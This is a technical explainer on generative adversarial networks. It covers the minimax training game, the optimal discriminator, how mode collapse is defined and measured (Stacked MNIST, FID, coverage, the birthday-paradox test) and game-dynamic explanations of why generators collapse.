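# Mode Collapse and Discriminator Overconfidence in Generative Adversarial Networks

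## How a generative adversarial network is trained

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a method for training a neural network to produce new samples, most often images, that resemble a collection of real ones. Two networks train against each other. The generator, G, turns random numbers into samples. The discriminator, D, receives both real data and G's samples and scores how likely each input is to be real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared G to counterfeiters and D to the police, whose competition forces both sides to improve.

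Training can fail in several ways, two of which researchers have studied extensively. In mode collapse, the generator's output varies much less than the data. In discriminator overconfidence, D assigns probabilities close to 0 or 1 to inputs unlike any it was trained on, though its training doesn't justify such confidence.

### The two networks and their updates

G's input is a latent code, z, which is a list of random numbers usually drawn from a normal distribution. G turns each code into one sample, G(z), in a single pass. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) used codes of only 64 numbers to generate face images of 256 by 256 pixels. Each of their two networks had about 25 million adjustable weights.

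The discriminator D takes an image and computes a logit, a raw score that can take any value. A fixed S-shaped function, the sigmoid, then converts the logit into a probability between 0 and 1, which D returns. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as the logit increases and 0 as it decreases.

Training alternates between updating D and updating G. In the 2014 algorithm, each round begins with a small batch of real examples and a small batch of fresh latent codes, which G turns into samples. A gradient step then adjusts D's weights to raise its scores on the real examples and lower them on the generated ones. After k such steps, the algorithm draws new latent codes, holds D's weights fixed, and adjusts G's weights to raise D's scores on the new samples.

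Goodfellow and colleagues did not train D to optimality before each change to G because the computation would be prohibitive and D would overfit a finite dataset. Alternating updates keep D close to its best response as long as G changes slowly. They used k = 1, the setting that requires the least computation. In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow (2016) still preferred one step for each network and reported that extra discriminator steps usually brought no clear improvement.

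### The value function and the optimal discriminator

A single quantity, the value function, describes the game:

$$V(G,D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big]}_{\text{real data}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]}_{\text{generated samples}}$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, taken over real examples x drawn from the data distribution $p_{\text{data}}$ in the first term and over latent codes z in the second. The first term grows as D's scores on real data approach 1, and the second grows as its scores on generated samples approach 0. D's updates push V up and G's updates push it down. This makes training a minimax game, in which the goal is to find the G that minimizes the highest value of V any D can reach.

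Suppose G stays fixed. Its samples then follow some fixed distribution, $p_{\text{model}}$, and the value function becomes one integral over all possible inputs:

$$V = \int \big[\, p_{\text{data}}(x) \log D(x) + p_{\text{model}}(x) \log(1 - D(x)) \,\big]\, dx$$

If D can take any value at each x independently of its values elsewhere, maximizing the integral means maximizing the bracket separately at every point. Write a for $p_{\text{data}}(x)$, b for $p_{\text{model}}(x)$ and y for D(x). The bracket is $a \log y + b \log(1-y)$, and its derivative, $a/y - b/(1-y)$, equals zero when $y = a/(a+b)$. The second derivative is negative, so this point is a maximum. The optimal discriminator is therefore

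$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{model}}(x)}$$

If the data have density 0.3 at some input and the generator has density 0.1, the optimal discriminator outputs D* = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The density ratio is 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, so the input is three times as likely under the data as under the generator. The logit of D* is ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. At every point, the logit of an optimal discriminator is the natural logarithm of the density ratio.

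D estimates the ratio from labelled examples alone, without computing either density, and is trained in the same way as any two-way classifier. Goodfellow calls this the key approximation behind GANs. The estimate is subject to overfitting and underfitting, as in other supervised learning.

The optimal score is also moderate. In the example, a score of 0.75 contributes 0.3 ln 0.75 + 0.1 ln 0.25, or about −0.225, to the value function. Raising the score to 0.9 lowers this to about −0.262, which is worse for D even though the input is more likely to be real. So where D has plenty of examples, its loss penalizes overconfidence and rewards calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If half of D's inputs are real, then three quarters of the inputs scored 0.75 should be real.

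Training pushes D toward D* only where there are examples. The formula leaves D* undefined where the real and generated densities are both zero, but a trained network still returns a score there. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike both the real data and the generated samples that D was trained on.

### What the generator learns from

The real data do not appear in G's part of the value function. G's weights, $\theta$, affect the loss only through D's score on a generated sample, and the chain rule splits that effect into two factors:

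$$\nabla_\theta D(G(z)) = \left(\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x D(x)\Big|_{x = G(z)}$$

The first factor describes how the sample would change if G's weights changed. The second is the slope of D at that sample, which gives the direction in which small changes to the pixels would raise the score fastest. Everything G learns about the data comes through this slope. Goodfellow counts that as a protection against overfitting, since G cannot in practice copy training images directly. But it also makes G dependent on D. If D is flat around a sample, G receives no signal there, and if D slopes the wrong way, G has no other information to correct the error.

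When D is close to optimal, its slope provides useful information for training G. D's score is high where G generates too few samples, as at the point where the data density is 0.3 and G's density is 0.1. Nearby samples move up the slope towards that point, which raises G's density there and lowers D*. Once G's density also reaches 0.3, D* is 0.5.

### What equilibrium means

An equilibrium of the game is a state in which neither network can reduce its own loss by changing its weights while the other's stay put. To find the best outcome for G, Goodfellow and colleagues substituted D* into the value function and obtained

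$$V(G, D^*) = -\log 4 + 2 \cdot \mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}})$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. It is never negative and is zero only when they are identical. The minimum is therefore −log 4, about −1.39, and G attains it only when $p_{\text{model}} = p_{\text{data}}$. D* is then 1/2 at every input that the data can produce, so D can do no better than random guessing.

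Real data tend to concentrate in regions called modes, such as one kind of handwritten digit. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives any probability. Equilibrium is a demanding condition because G's support must match that of the data, and every mode must appear in its proper proportion. A generator that produces too little variety has therefore not reached equilibrium. Nothing in the value function favours a narrow generator over a complete one.

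Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training converges to this equilibrium if D reaches its optimum at every step and each small update changes the distribution $p_{\text{model}}$ directly. In practice, updates change the generator's weights, and training may never reach the equilibrium.

### The non-saturating loss

The original GAN paper did not recommend the minimax loss for practical use. Early in training, G's samples are poor, and D classifies them as fake with near certainty. In the minimax game, G minimizes log(1 − D(G(z))), which is almost flat when D(G(z)) is close to 0. The loss therefore saturates, and G gets the weakest gradient when its samples need the most improvement.

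Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had G maximize log D(G(z)) instead. This non-saturating loss and the minimax loss both fall as D's score rises, so their gradients for any single sample point in the same direction but differ in size. With respect to D's logit, the slope of the minimax loss has size D and the slope of the non-saturating loss has size 1 − D. For a sample that D scores at 0.01, the slopes are 0.01 and 0.99. They are equal at a score of 0.5, and above that the non-saturating loss has the smaller slope.

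The change does not affect D's loss, so the derivation of D* still holds and the equilibrium stays where it was. But the game is no longer zero-sum, so no single value function describes it. The result about the Jensen–Shannon divergence applies only to the minimax version. Goodfellow describes the replacement as a heuristic whose sole motivation is to give each network a strong gradient when it is losing. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) still uses it to train large text-to-image generators.

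### Adversarial training today

Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, have replaced GANs as the dominant method for generating images. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*, credit them with more stable training, flexible conditioning and broad coverage of the data's modes. But they are slower than GANs. An early diffusion model needed 1,000 passes through its network to generate one image, and standard samplers still need tens, while a GAN needs one.

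Much of the current work on adversarial losses aims to close that gap. In adversarial distillation, a pretrained diffusion model is trained to generate in one to four steps, while a discriminator compares its output with real images or with the output of the original, slower model. *Accelerating Inference in Diffusion and Flow-Matching Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites one such system, SANA-Sprint, which makes a 1024-by-1024 image in about 0.1 seconds on one H100 processor. The adversarial loss usually supplements another objective, but Li and colleagues used it alone and obtained one-step generators that beat their multi-step originals on Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of image quality on which lower is better. Evans, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Audio 3*, also used adversarial training to reduce the number of sampling steps for audio, and their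 models generate up to 6 minutes 20 seconds of it in under two seconds on a data-centre processor.

GANs trained from scratch also remain competitive with other models that generate an image in one step. In *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026) report a GAN with an FID of 1.56 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The best one-step diffusion or flow model in their comparison scored 1.72. The best multi-step model scored 1.13 but needed 500 network evaluations per image.

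Adversarial training still has its old problems. *Self-Adversarial One Step Generation via Condition Shifting* (2026) proposes doing without a separate discriminator because one adds instability and overhead. Gao and colleagues warn that distillation objectives of this kind can reduce diversity while improving fidelity. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes mode collapse as "the central concern with adversarial training".

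## What mode collapse is and how it is detected

In the 2014 paper that introduced GANs, Goodfellow and colleagues warned that training the generator too much without updating the discriminator leads to "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps so many latent codes to the same output that its samples lack the variety of the data. In 2016 Goodfellow called this mode collapse. The generator rarely collapses completely, to essentially one output. Partial collapse, in which many generated images share the same colours or textures or show the same dog from different angles, is common.

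Each of those dog pictures might pass for a photograph, so a single sample can't reveal partial collapse. Detecting it requires comparing the variety of many samples with the variety of the data, and researchers still have no fully reliable way to do this for photographs.

### Definitions and forms

Researchers have not settled on one definition of mode collapse. *An In-Depth Review and Analysis of Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Barsha and Eberle, 2025) describes it as a failure to produce outputs that capture every aspect of the real data's diversity. Taken literally, this definition applies to almost every generator, so it is more useful to ask how much diversity is missing.

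*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) points out that "mode collapse" has two meanings. It can mean that G loses part of the data, as when a model trained on animal pictures that include lizards never generates a lizard. It can also mean that distant latent codes produce the same output, such as one particular picture of a lizard. Either can happen without the other. For example, if G ignored the sign of the first number in z, every image would come from two distant codes, but the distribution of images could still match the data exactly.

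One definition of mode collapse uses the distribution of outputs alone. A generator shows (ε, δ)-mode collapse if some set of possible outputs has probability at least δ under the data but at most ε under the generator, where ε is smaller than δ. If lizards make up 5% of the real pictures and 0.1% of the generated ones, the generator shows (0.001, 0.05)-mode collapse. This definition doesn't require dividing the data into modes, which helps with photographs, where the boundaries between modes are unclear.

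It also distinguishes between generators that look equally good by other measures. Suppose the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Generator A spreads its samples evenly between 0.2 and 1. Generator B covers the whole range, but with density 0.6 below 0.5 and density 1.4 above it. Both have a total variation distance of 0.2 from the data, which is the largest gap between the generator's probability and the data's on any set of inputs. But A has the more severe collapse, because it never produces the lowest fifth of the data, while B produces it with probability 0.12.

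A's failure is mode dropping, in which whole regions of the data never appear in the output. Much of the literature uses "mode dropping" and "mode collapse" interchangeably. Huang and colleagues do too, although they note that "collapse" technically refers to a generator with very limited output, such as one image for the entire distribution.

In intra-mode collapse, G reaches every mode but its samples within a mode are nearly alike. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (Lin, Huang and Liu, 2026) shows how this differs from mode dropping, using several clusters of points in a plane. An ordinary GAN covered one cluster poorly. With a gradient penalty, which discourages steep changes in D's score, G reached all the clusters but packed its samples tightly inside each one. A remedy for mode dropping can therefore leave intra-mode collapse unsolved.

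A GAN can also lose some kinds of variation while keeping others. Photographs vary continuously in colour, lighting and pose, and these variations form a smooth surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) described collapse onto a sub-manifold, a smaller surface inside the full one. To isolate it, they gave each handwritten digit a single colour drawn at random from a normal distribution, trained GANs on the result, and compared the colours of generated and real digits. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of colours was 0.034 for their largest ordinary GAN and 0.073 for one with layers a quarter as wide. People looking at the samples could hardly notice the missing colours.

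### Borderline cases

A generator that produces only one flawless image of each of the ten digits, all equally often, has no mode dropping if each digit counts as one mode. But it shows the most extreme form of intra-mode collapse. It also meets the (ε, δ) definition of mode collapse, because nearly all the probability of the real data lies on other images, to which the generator assigns zero probability.

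A generator can also produce every mode in the wrong proportions. *Kolmogorov-Smirnov GAN* (2024) describes an ordinary GAN that in every run produced all ten digits of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but not equally often. Whether this counts as collapse depends on its severity. If one digit made up 91% of the output and each of the others 1%, the support would still include all ten digits, but the output would vary far less than the data, where those nine digits together make up 90%. If one digit made up 11% of the output and another 9%, instead of 10% each, the output would vary almost as much as the data.

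Some loss of variety is deliberate. Users of a trained generator sometimes truncate the latent code, drawing codes only from near the centre of the normal distribution. The samples then tend to look more typical and vary less. Truncation leaves G's weights unchanged, and drawing from the full distribution restores the variety, so it isn't a training failure. But it lowers measured diversity, so comparing two generators is misleading if only one of them used truncated codes.

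### Failures that resemble mode collapse

Memorisation, in which a generator reproduces its training images, is a different fault from lack of variety. A generator that returned each of 50,000 training images equally often would cover the modes of the training set in the right proportions but create nothing new. A generator can also lack variety without memorising. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, found generators whose outputs repeated, and then searched the training data for the repeated images. The closest training images were clearly different, so these generators were producing a limited set of new images.

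Training diverges when gradients grow out of control and the samples become useless. Huang and colleagues observed both divergence and mode collapse on Stacked MNIST, a test dataset with 1,000 known modes. With a gradient penalty on real images only, training diverged early and there was no result to score. A penalty on both real and generated images made training with the ordinary GAN loss stable, but the generator covered only 693 modes, so stable training is not evidence that the samples are varied.

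Averaging over runs can make a failure to converge look like mode collapse. In *Kolmogorov-Smirnov GAN*, four of five runs of an ordinary GAN covered about 985 of the 1,000 modes of Stacked MNIST, while the fifth failed to converge and covered 98. The average of 808 makes it look as if the GAN typically dropped about a fifth of the modes.

Model collapse, a different problem with a similar name, occurs when developers train a model on the output of earlier models and repeat this over several generations. Rare cases disappear first, and eventually most of the variation is gone. Mode collapse in a GAN can occur in a single round of training, even when all the training data are real.

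### Counting modes on Stacked MNIST

Mode dropping is easiest to measure when the modes are known in advance, as they are in Stacked MNIST. Metz and colleagues built this dataset by adapting an earlier group's technique. They picked three MNIST digits at random and placed one in each of an image's red, green and blue channels. Each channel can hold any of ten digits, so there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible combinations, each counted as one mode.

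Each generator was scored on a set of 25,600 samples, and a separate network, already trained to recognise digits, classified the digit in each channel. A mode counts as covered if at least one sample falls in it. Each mode should appear about 26 times in a set of that size. The rule is lenient because a mode that G produces at only a twenty-sixth of the correct rate would still count as covered in about 63% of such sets.

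The usual companion to the count is the reverse KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which reflects proportions as well. Let $q_k$ be the share of generated samples in mode k and $p_k$ the share of real data, here 1/1,000:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The result is 0 if all the proportions match. If a generator covers 500 of the 1,000 modes evenly, each covered mode has $q_k$ = 1/500, twice its proper share, so each logarithm is ln 2. The shares add up to 1, so the total is also ln 2, or about 0.69. The missing modes add nothing to the sum because their $q_k$ is zero. They raise the divergence only because the covered modes receive too much probability.

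*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, gives a general version of this result. For a mixture of non-overlapping components, the reverse KL divergence from one component to the whole mixture is minus the logarithm of that component's weight. In the example, the 500 covered modes together form a component of weight 1/2, and −ln(1/2) = ln 2. Losing a small component therefore raises the reverse KL very little. A generator that drops one mode in 1,000 and is otherwise perfect has a reverse KL of about 0.001. The forward KL divergence, which exchanges the roles of p and q, would be infinite if even one mode were missing.

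The mode count and the reverse KL can be used together to separate the effect of missing modes from that of uneven proportions. If G covers m of the 1,000 modes, the reverse KL equals ln(1000/m) plus a term for unevenness among the covered modes. Huang and colleagues reported a reverse KL of 0.927 for the GAN that covered 693 modes. Missing modes account for ln(1000/693), or about 0.37, and uneven proportions for the other 0.56. The count alone misses uneven proportions. In the MNIST run in *Kolmogorov-Smirnov GAN*, the ordinary GAN covered all ten digits but had an average reverse KL of 0.60, the same as a generator that covered between five and six digits evenly would have. Two other training losses gave values below 0.01.

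Even a perfect generator would not fill all 1,000 modes equally in a sample of 25,600. Chance alone would produce an average reverse KL of about 999 / (2 × 25,600), or 0.02, so differences smaller than that mean little.

Neither number reflects variety within a mode, because both use only the digit labels. A generator with one fixed image for each of the 1,000 combinations would get a perfect score. A GAN trained with a loss developed by Huang and colleagues covers all 1,000 modes with a reverse KL of 0.078. But when Lin, Huang and Liu trained a GAN with that loss on simple two-dimensional data, it still showed intra-mode collapse. The recognition network can also assign a digit to a malformed image, so a poor sample may add a mode to the count. Lin, Khetan and colleagues noted that such measures work only on datasets whose modes are known, which excludes most datasets of photographs.

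### Scores for photographs

Looking at samples is a poor way to detect mode collapse. A page of 100 images can't show whether G covers 1,000 modes, and dropping modes may make the page look better, since G can devote its capacity to the most common kinds of image. Metz and colleagues trained four versions of a GAN on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and saw no obvious difference in quality between the versions.

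They then tested whether each generator could reproduce particular training images. For each image, they searched for the latent code whose output came closest to it pixel by pixel. If the generator has dropped a mode, no code should give a good match for images from that mode. Of the four generators, the ordinary GAN gave the best match for only 0.63% of the images, and the version with the strongest remedy did so for 61%. Distances between random pairs of samples were also smaller for the ordinary GAN than for real images, which suggests that its samples were less varied. Both methods depend on pixel distances, which correspond only loosely to how similar images look to people, and the search may miss a good code that exists.

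#### Inception score

Most later work relies on scores computed with a pretrained network. The Inception score uses a classifier called Inception, which assigns each generated image x a probability for every class y:

$$\text{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(y)\big)\Big)$$

Here p(y | x) is the classifier's predicted class distribution for one generated image, and p(y) is the average of these distributions over all generated images. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images are spread over many classes. The score doesn't use the real data. With ten classes, the highest possible score is 10, and a generator that produces only one perfect image per class reaches it.

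Arora and Zhang found a milder case of this in practice. They examined a Stacked GAN (a design unrelated to Stacked MNIST) that had an Inception score of 8.59 and was, by their account, the best generative model for CIFAR-10 at the time. Batches of only 50 generated cars or 50 generated frogs contained near-identical pairs more than half the time.

#### Fréchet Inception Distance

FID does use the real data. Its computation starts by passing real and generated images through the Inception network and recording a long list of features for each image. It then summarises each collection by the mean μ and the covariance Σ of those features, and compares the summaries:

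$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The subscripts r and g stand for real and generated images. Lack of variety shrinks Σ_g and so usually increases FID, but poor image quality also increases it, so the two causes can't be told apart from FID alone. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a generator with the right mean but half the standard deviation has a distance of 0.25, and so does one with the right standard deviation but a mean that is off by 0.5.

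Two distributions can have the same mean and standard deviation but differ greatly in other ways. A generator that produces only −1 and +1, equally often, has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the real data follow a standard normal distribution, a distance computed only from the mean and standard deviation is zero, even though the generator produces just two values and the real data never repeat.

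#### Precision, recall and coverage

Researchers use pairs of scores, such as precision and recall, to measure quality and variety separately. Precision is the share of generated samples that lie close to real data, and recall is the share of real data that lies close to generated samples. A generator that produces excellent pictures of only a few modes has high precision and low recall.

Recall depends heavily on how "close" is defined. In the widely used version, a ball surrounds each generated sample and extends to one of its nearest generated neighbours. A real image counts as reached if it falls inside any ball. A stray sample far from the others has a large ball, so a few strays can make a large part of the data count as reached. Strays have little effect on a later score, coverage, which places the balls around the real images instead and measures the share of balls that contain at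 least one generated sample.

Recall can be high when coverage is low. Lin, Huang and Liu trained GANs on points spread evenly around a ring, where there are no separate modes to drop. With a gradient penalty, recall was 0.948 but coverage was only 0.372, because the samples bunched up on short arcs. Their own method, which penalises G when the latent code can't be recovered from its output, raised coverage to 0.851 but barely changed recall, at 0.962. They conclude that recall doesn't reflect how samples are distributed within the regions G reaches. Their test with separate clusters is an exception, since the GAN that reached every cluster but packed its samples tightly had a recall of only 0.267.

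The same disagreement appears with photographs. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, the method raised coverage from 0.637 to 0.731 while recall stayed at about 0.42. FID can also miss differences in coverage. With augmentation, an ordinary StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN for images, had an FID of 3.19 and a coverage of 0.78. A version with an extra term meant to increase diversity had almost the same FID, 3.16, but a coverage of only 0.52.

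Coverage also has weaknesses. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of quality and diversity scores, including the ones described here, on artificial data where the right answer was known. In one test they removed nine of ten modes, either one at a time or by shrinking all nine together. In others they added modes absent from the real data, or replaced two separate modes with one broad cluster that covered both. Every score failed many of the tests, and some failed to measure the basic property they were designed for. Real datasets are probably no easier, because they can combine several of these difficulties, while the tests changed one thing at a time. Agreement between several scores is better evidence than any single score.

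### The birthday paradox test

Arora and Zhang proposed a test that estimates how many distinct images a generator can produce. It relies on a familiar fact about birthdays: in a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly better than even, although there are 365 possible days. Repeats appear early, when the sample is only about as large as the square root of the number of possibilities. If a generator produces N different images equally often, the probability of at least one repeat among s samples is approximately

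$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{s^2}{2N}\right)$$

The test has four steps:

1. Generate a batch of s images.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to pick out the 20 or so most similar pairs.
3. Have a person check those pairs for duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches to estimate how often duplicates occur.

If about half of the batches of s images contain a duplicate, the size of the generator's support is roughly s². The generator's output varies continuously, so two images almost never match in every pixel, and a person looks for near-duplicates instead. A poor similarity measure will miss some of them, and finding more could only lower the estimate, so Arora and Zhang treat their figures as upper bounds.

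They applied the test to faces from CelebA, which contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For DCGAN, an early GAN design built from convolutional networks, at least half of the batches of about 400 images contained a duplicate. That suggests a support of around 400², or 160,000 faces, which is fewer than the training set contains. For a probability of one half, the exponential formula gives a somewhat lower figure of N = 400² / (2 ln 2), or about 115,000. In batches of 640, the probability of a duplicate rose to 90%, which corresponds to a support of about 89,000. These figures are only estimates of scale. For ALI, another GAN design, half of the batches contained duplicates when the batch size reached 1,000, which suggests a support of about a million.

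Real faces vary so much in features, expression, pose and lighting that the number of possible photographs is practically unlimited.

The estimate assumes that all the images are about equally likely. Arora and Zhang give a counterexample in which a generator produces one particular image 10% of the time and the rest of the time draws evenly from an enormous number of others. A batch of 20 would contain that image at least twice about 61% of the time, so the test would suggest a support of a few hundred when the true number is huge. How often images repeat depends on the sum of their squared probabilities. The inverse of that sum is an effective number of images, which is at most 100 in this example. Arora and Zhang reply that such unevenness is itself a failure of training. This is reasonable if the question is whether G's output varies as much as the data, but then the result is evidence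 of repetition and doesn't measure the support.

The test also can't show which images are missing. A generator that produced a billion different men's faces and no women's would pass. The test needs sharp images, so Arora and Zhang could not apply it properly to variational autoencoders, an older kind of generative model whose faces were too blurry for a person to decide whether two were the same. On pictures of bedrooms, the most similar pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which made up 43 of 900 samples.

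Other groups have since repeated the test on faces. Lin, Khetan and colleagues used batches of 1,024 images and took the majority vote of three reviewers. Between 42% and 100% of DCGAN's batches contained a duplicate, depending on the size of the discriminator. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) replaced pixel distance with FaceNet, a face-recognition network, and found duplicates in more than half of batches of 250. That suggests a support of about 60,000, three times the size of the generator's training set. This does not show that the generator was less varied than the 2017 DCGAN, because FaceNet may find similar faces that a pixel comparison would miss, and the two generators had different training data.

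### Conflicting scores for the same method

Published Stacked MNIST scores for unrolled GANs differ by a factor of almost 17, even though everyone counts the same 1,000 modes. In an unrolled GAN, each update of G takes into account how D would respond over its next few updates. Metz and colleagues, who invented the method, reported 817.4 modes. Lin, Khetan and colleagues list that result in one table and 48.7 modes in another, which they copied from a different group's comparison.

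The two scores come from different networks. Metz and colleagues had found that GANs of reasonable size covered all 1,000 modes without unrolling, so the dataset was too easy to show any benefit from unrolling. They therefore shrank both networks until the ordinary GAN failed. Their generator's layers had 64, 32, 16 and 8 channels. A full-sized discriminator had layers of 8, 16 and 32 channels, and they used versions with half or a quarter as many. The half-sized version had only about 2,000 weights. The score of 48.7 comes from a comparison that used standard DCGAN networks. When Lin, Khetan and colleagues repeated that experiment, their DCGAN discriminator had 4.3 million weights.

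| Networks | Modes, ordinary GAN | Modes, unrolled GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DCGAN | 99.0 | 48.7 |
| Small, quarter-sized discriminator | 30.6 | 327.2 (10 steps) |
| Small, half-sized discriminator | 628.0 | 817.4 (10 steps) |
| Reasonably sized networks of Metz and colleagues | 1,000 | no count given |

The choice of networks changes even the ranking of the methods. Unrolling increases the number of modes covered on the small networks but reduces it on the standard DCGAN.

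Network size alone doesn't explain the results, since the large DCGAN did far worse than the reasonably sized networks of Metz and colleagues. Lin, Khetan and colleagues list differences in the number of unrolling steps, discriminator size, the design of both networks and training length. The ratio of updates may also matter. When they repeated the DCGAN experiment, they updated G twice for every update of D, and their ordinary GAN covered 78.9 modes, close to the 99.0 in the copied results. Metz and colleagues alternated single updates when they trained their reasonably sized networks. The 2014 paper had warned against training G more than D, but neither group varied this ratio by itself on Stacked MNIST, so its effect on the scores is unknown.

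Results also vary by chance. The ordinary GAN with small networks covered 628.0 modes with a standard error of 141, and Lin, Khetan and colleagues obtained 487.7 with the same design. Across these papers, GANs with the ordinary loss cover from 31 to all 1,000 modes, so a new method's count means little without a count from an ordinary GAN that uses the same networks and training schedule.

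## How the training game drives a generator to collapse

The value function doesn't favour a narrow generator, so most explanations of mode collapse concern how training searches for the equilibrium. During training, each network adjusts to the other's current weights, D scores samples one at a time, and all of G's samples depend on the same weights. A competing explanation is that the divergence measured by the loss causes the collapse.

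### The best response to a fixed discriminator

While G updates, D's weights stay fixed. Suppose G could move its samples anywhere, and let x* be the input that D scores highest. Every sample then satisfies D(G(z)) ≤ D(x*), so

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\big] \;\ge\; \log(1 - D(x^*))$$

with equality if G(z) = x* for every latent code. G's best response to a fixed D is therefore to put all its probability on one point. The same holds for the non-saturating loss, which also falls as D's score rises. Metz and colleagues conclude that each ordinary update of G is a partial collapse towards a single point.

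If several inputs tie for the highest score, however, G can spread its samples over them without increasing its loss. At equilibrium, D outputs 1/2 on all the data, so a generator that reproduces the full data distribution is a best response, but so is one that repeats a single real image.

In a two-mode example away from equilibrium, the data split evenly between A and B, but G produces only A. Then D*(A) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3, and D*(B) = 1 because no generated samples fall there. Under the non-saturating loss, a sample at A has a loss of −ln(1/3), or about 1.10, and a sample at B has a loss of zero. If G moves a share q of its samples to B while D stays fixed, its average loss is 1.10(1 − q). G would match the data at q = 1/2, but its loss keeps falling until every sample is at B. D then adjusts to D*(B) = 1/3 and D*(A) = 1, and G moves its samples back to A.

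The outcome differs if D is updated after every small shift in G. At q = 0.25 the optimal scores are 0.40 for A and 0.67 for B, so the pull towards B is already weaker. At q = 0.5 both scores are 1/2 and the pull disappears. Whether G spreads across A and B or jumps to B therefore depends on how far it moves before D adjusts.

Metz and colleagues observed the jumping version on a simple dataset of eight Gaussians, small round clusters of points arranged in a ring. An ordinary GAN put nearly all its samples on one cluster at a time. As D learned to reject that cluster, G moved to another, without ever settling. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where alternating gradient steps with a fixed learning rate also fail to converge. A larger GAN that drew MNIST digits one column at a time behaved similarly, cycling through digit-like blobs.

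When G's updates on the ring took D's next ten updates into account, G quickly spread over all eight clusters. This is good evidence for the best-response account, because D's update rule was the same in both runs. But the account is an idealisation and doesn't by itself explain why samples that start in different places end up together, since a real update moves each sample only a short way along D's slope.

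### Minimax and maximin

Goodfellow describes the same problem in terms of the order of two operations. The GAN game asks for

$$\min_G \max_D V(G,D)$$

in which D responds to each candidate generator, so a narrow generator pays for what it leaves out. If the order is reversed, to max over D of min over G, it is G that responds to a fixed D, and a single point is enough. Simultaneous gradient descent treats the other network's weights as constants at each step and doesn't clearly favour either order. Goodfellow's view is that practitioners hope for minimax behaviour and often get maximin.

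The maximin problem is easy to solve if D can take any value at each input. Let m be D's highest score. After G's best response, the value is the average of log D(x) over real data plus log(1 − m). D does best by giving every real input the score m, which makes the value log m + log(1 − m). This is largest at m = 1/2, where it equals −log 4.

The minimax value is also −log 4, but the two orders differ in which generators attain it. In the minimax problem, only a generator that matches the data distribution does. In the maximin problem, D is 1/2 on all real data, so a generator that repeats one real image does as well as one that reproduces the whole data distribution. Under maximin, collapse is therefore possible but not necessary. But if D's score is even slightly higher at one input than at all others, G's only best response is to produce that input every time.

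### Orbits around the equilibrium

Even a game with only two adjustable numbers can fail to converge. In Goodfellow's example the value function is V = xy. One player changes x to reduce V and the other changes y to increase it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. With infinitely small steps, gradient descent follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x$$

Differentiating the second equation and substituting the first gives d²y/dt² = −y, which has sines and cosines as solutions:

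$$x(t) = x_0\cos t - y_0\sin t, \qquad y(t) = x_0\sin t + y_0\cos t$$

The players circle the equilibrium forever, because x² + y² never changes. Starting from (1, 0), they reach (0, 1) after a quarter turn. There x is at its equilibrium value, but y is at its largest, so x keeps moving past it.

Finite steps make this worse. If both players move at the same time with step size h, each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + h². With h = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium grows by about 64% in 100 steps.

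Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same orbit in a minimal GAN, the Dirac-GAN. All the real data sit at 0, G produces a single point θ, and D's logit is ψx, a line with slope ψ. The slope pushes the point towards 0 and steepens until the point gets there, so the point overshoots to the other side. Simultaneous updates spiral outwards at any learning rate, and alternating updates cycle. With the non-saturating loss, training with infinitely small steps converges, but extremely slowly.

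A GAN need not cycle. An earlier proof, which Mescheder and colleagues discuss, shows that training converges if it starts near the equilibrium and both distributions have a density over the whole input space. Photographs probably violate that density condition, since they concentrate near a thin surface within the space of all possible images. The ordinary loss then does not flatten D's slope in directions that lead off the surface.

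The Dirac-GAN's data have only one mode, so its orbit can't be mode collapse. The orbit shows that training may never settle, which is a separate failure. Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020) distinguish the two explicitly in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, noting that training can cycle around a good solution as easily as around a collapsed one.

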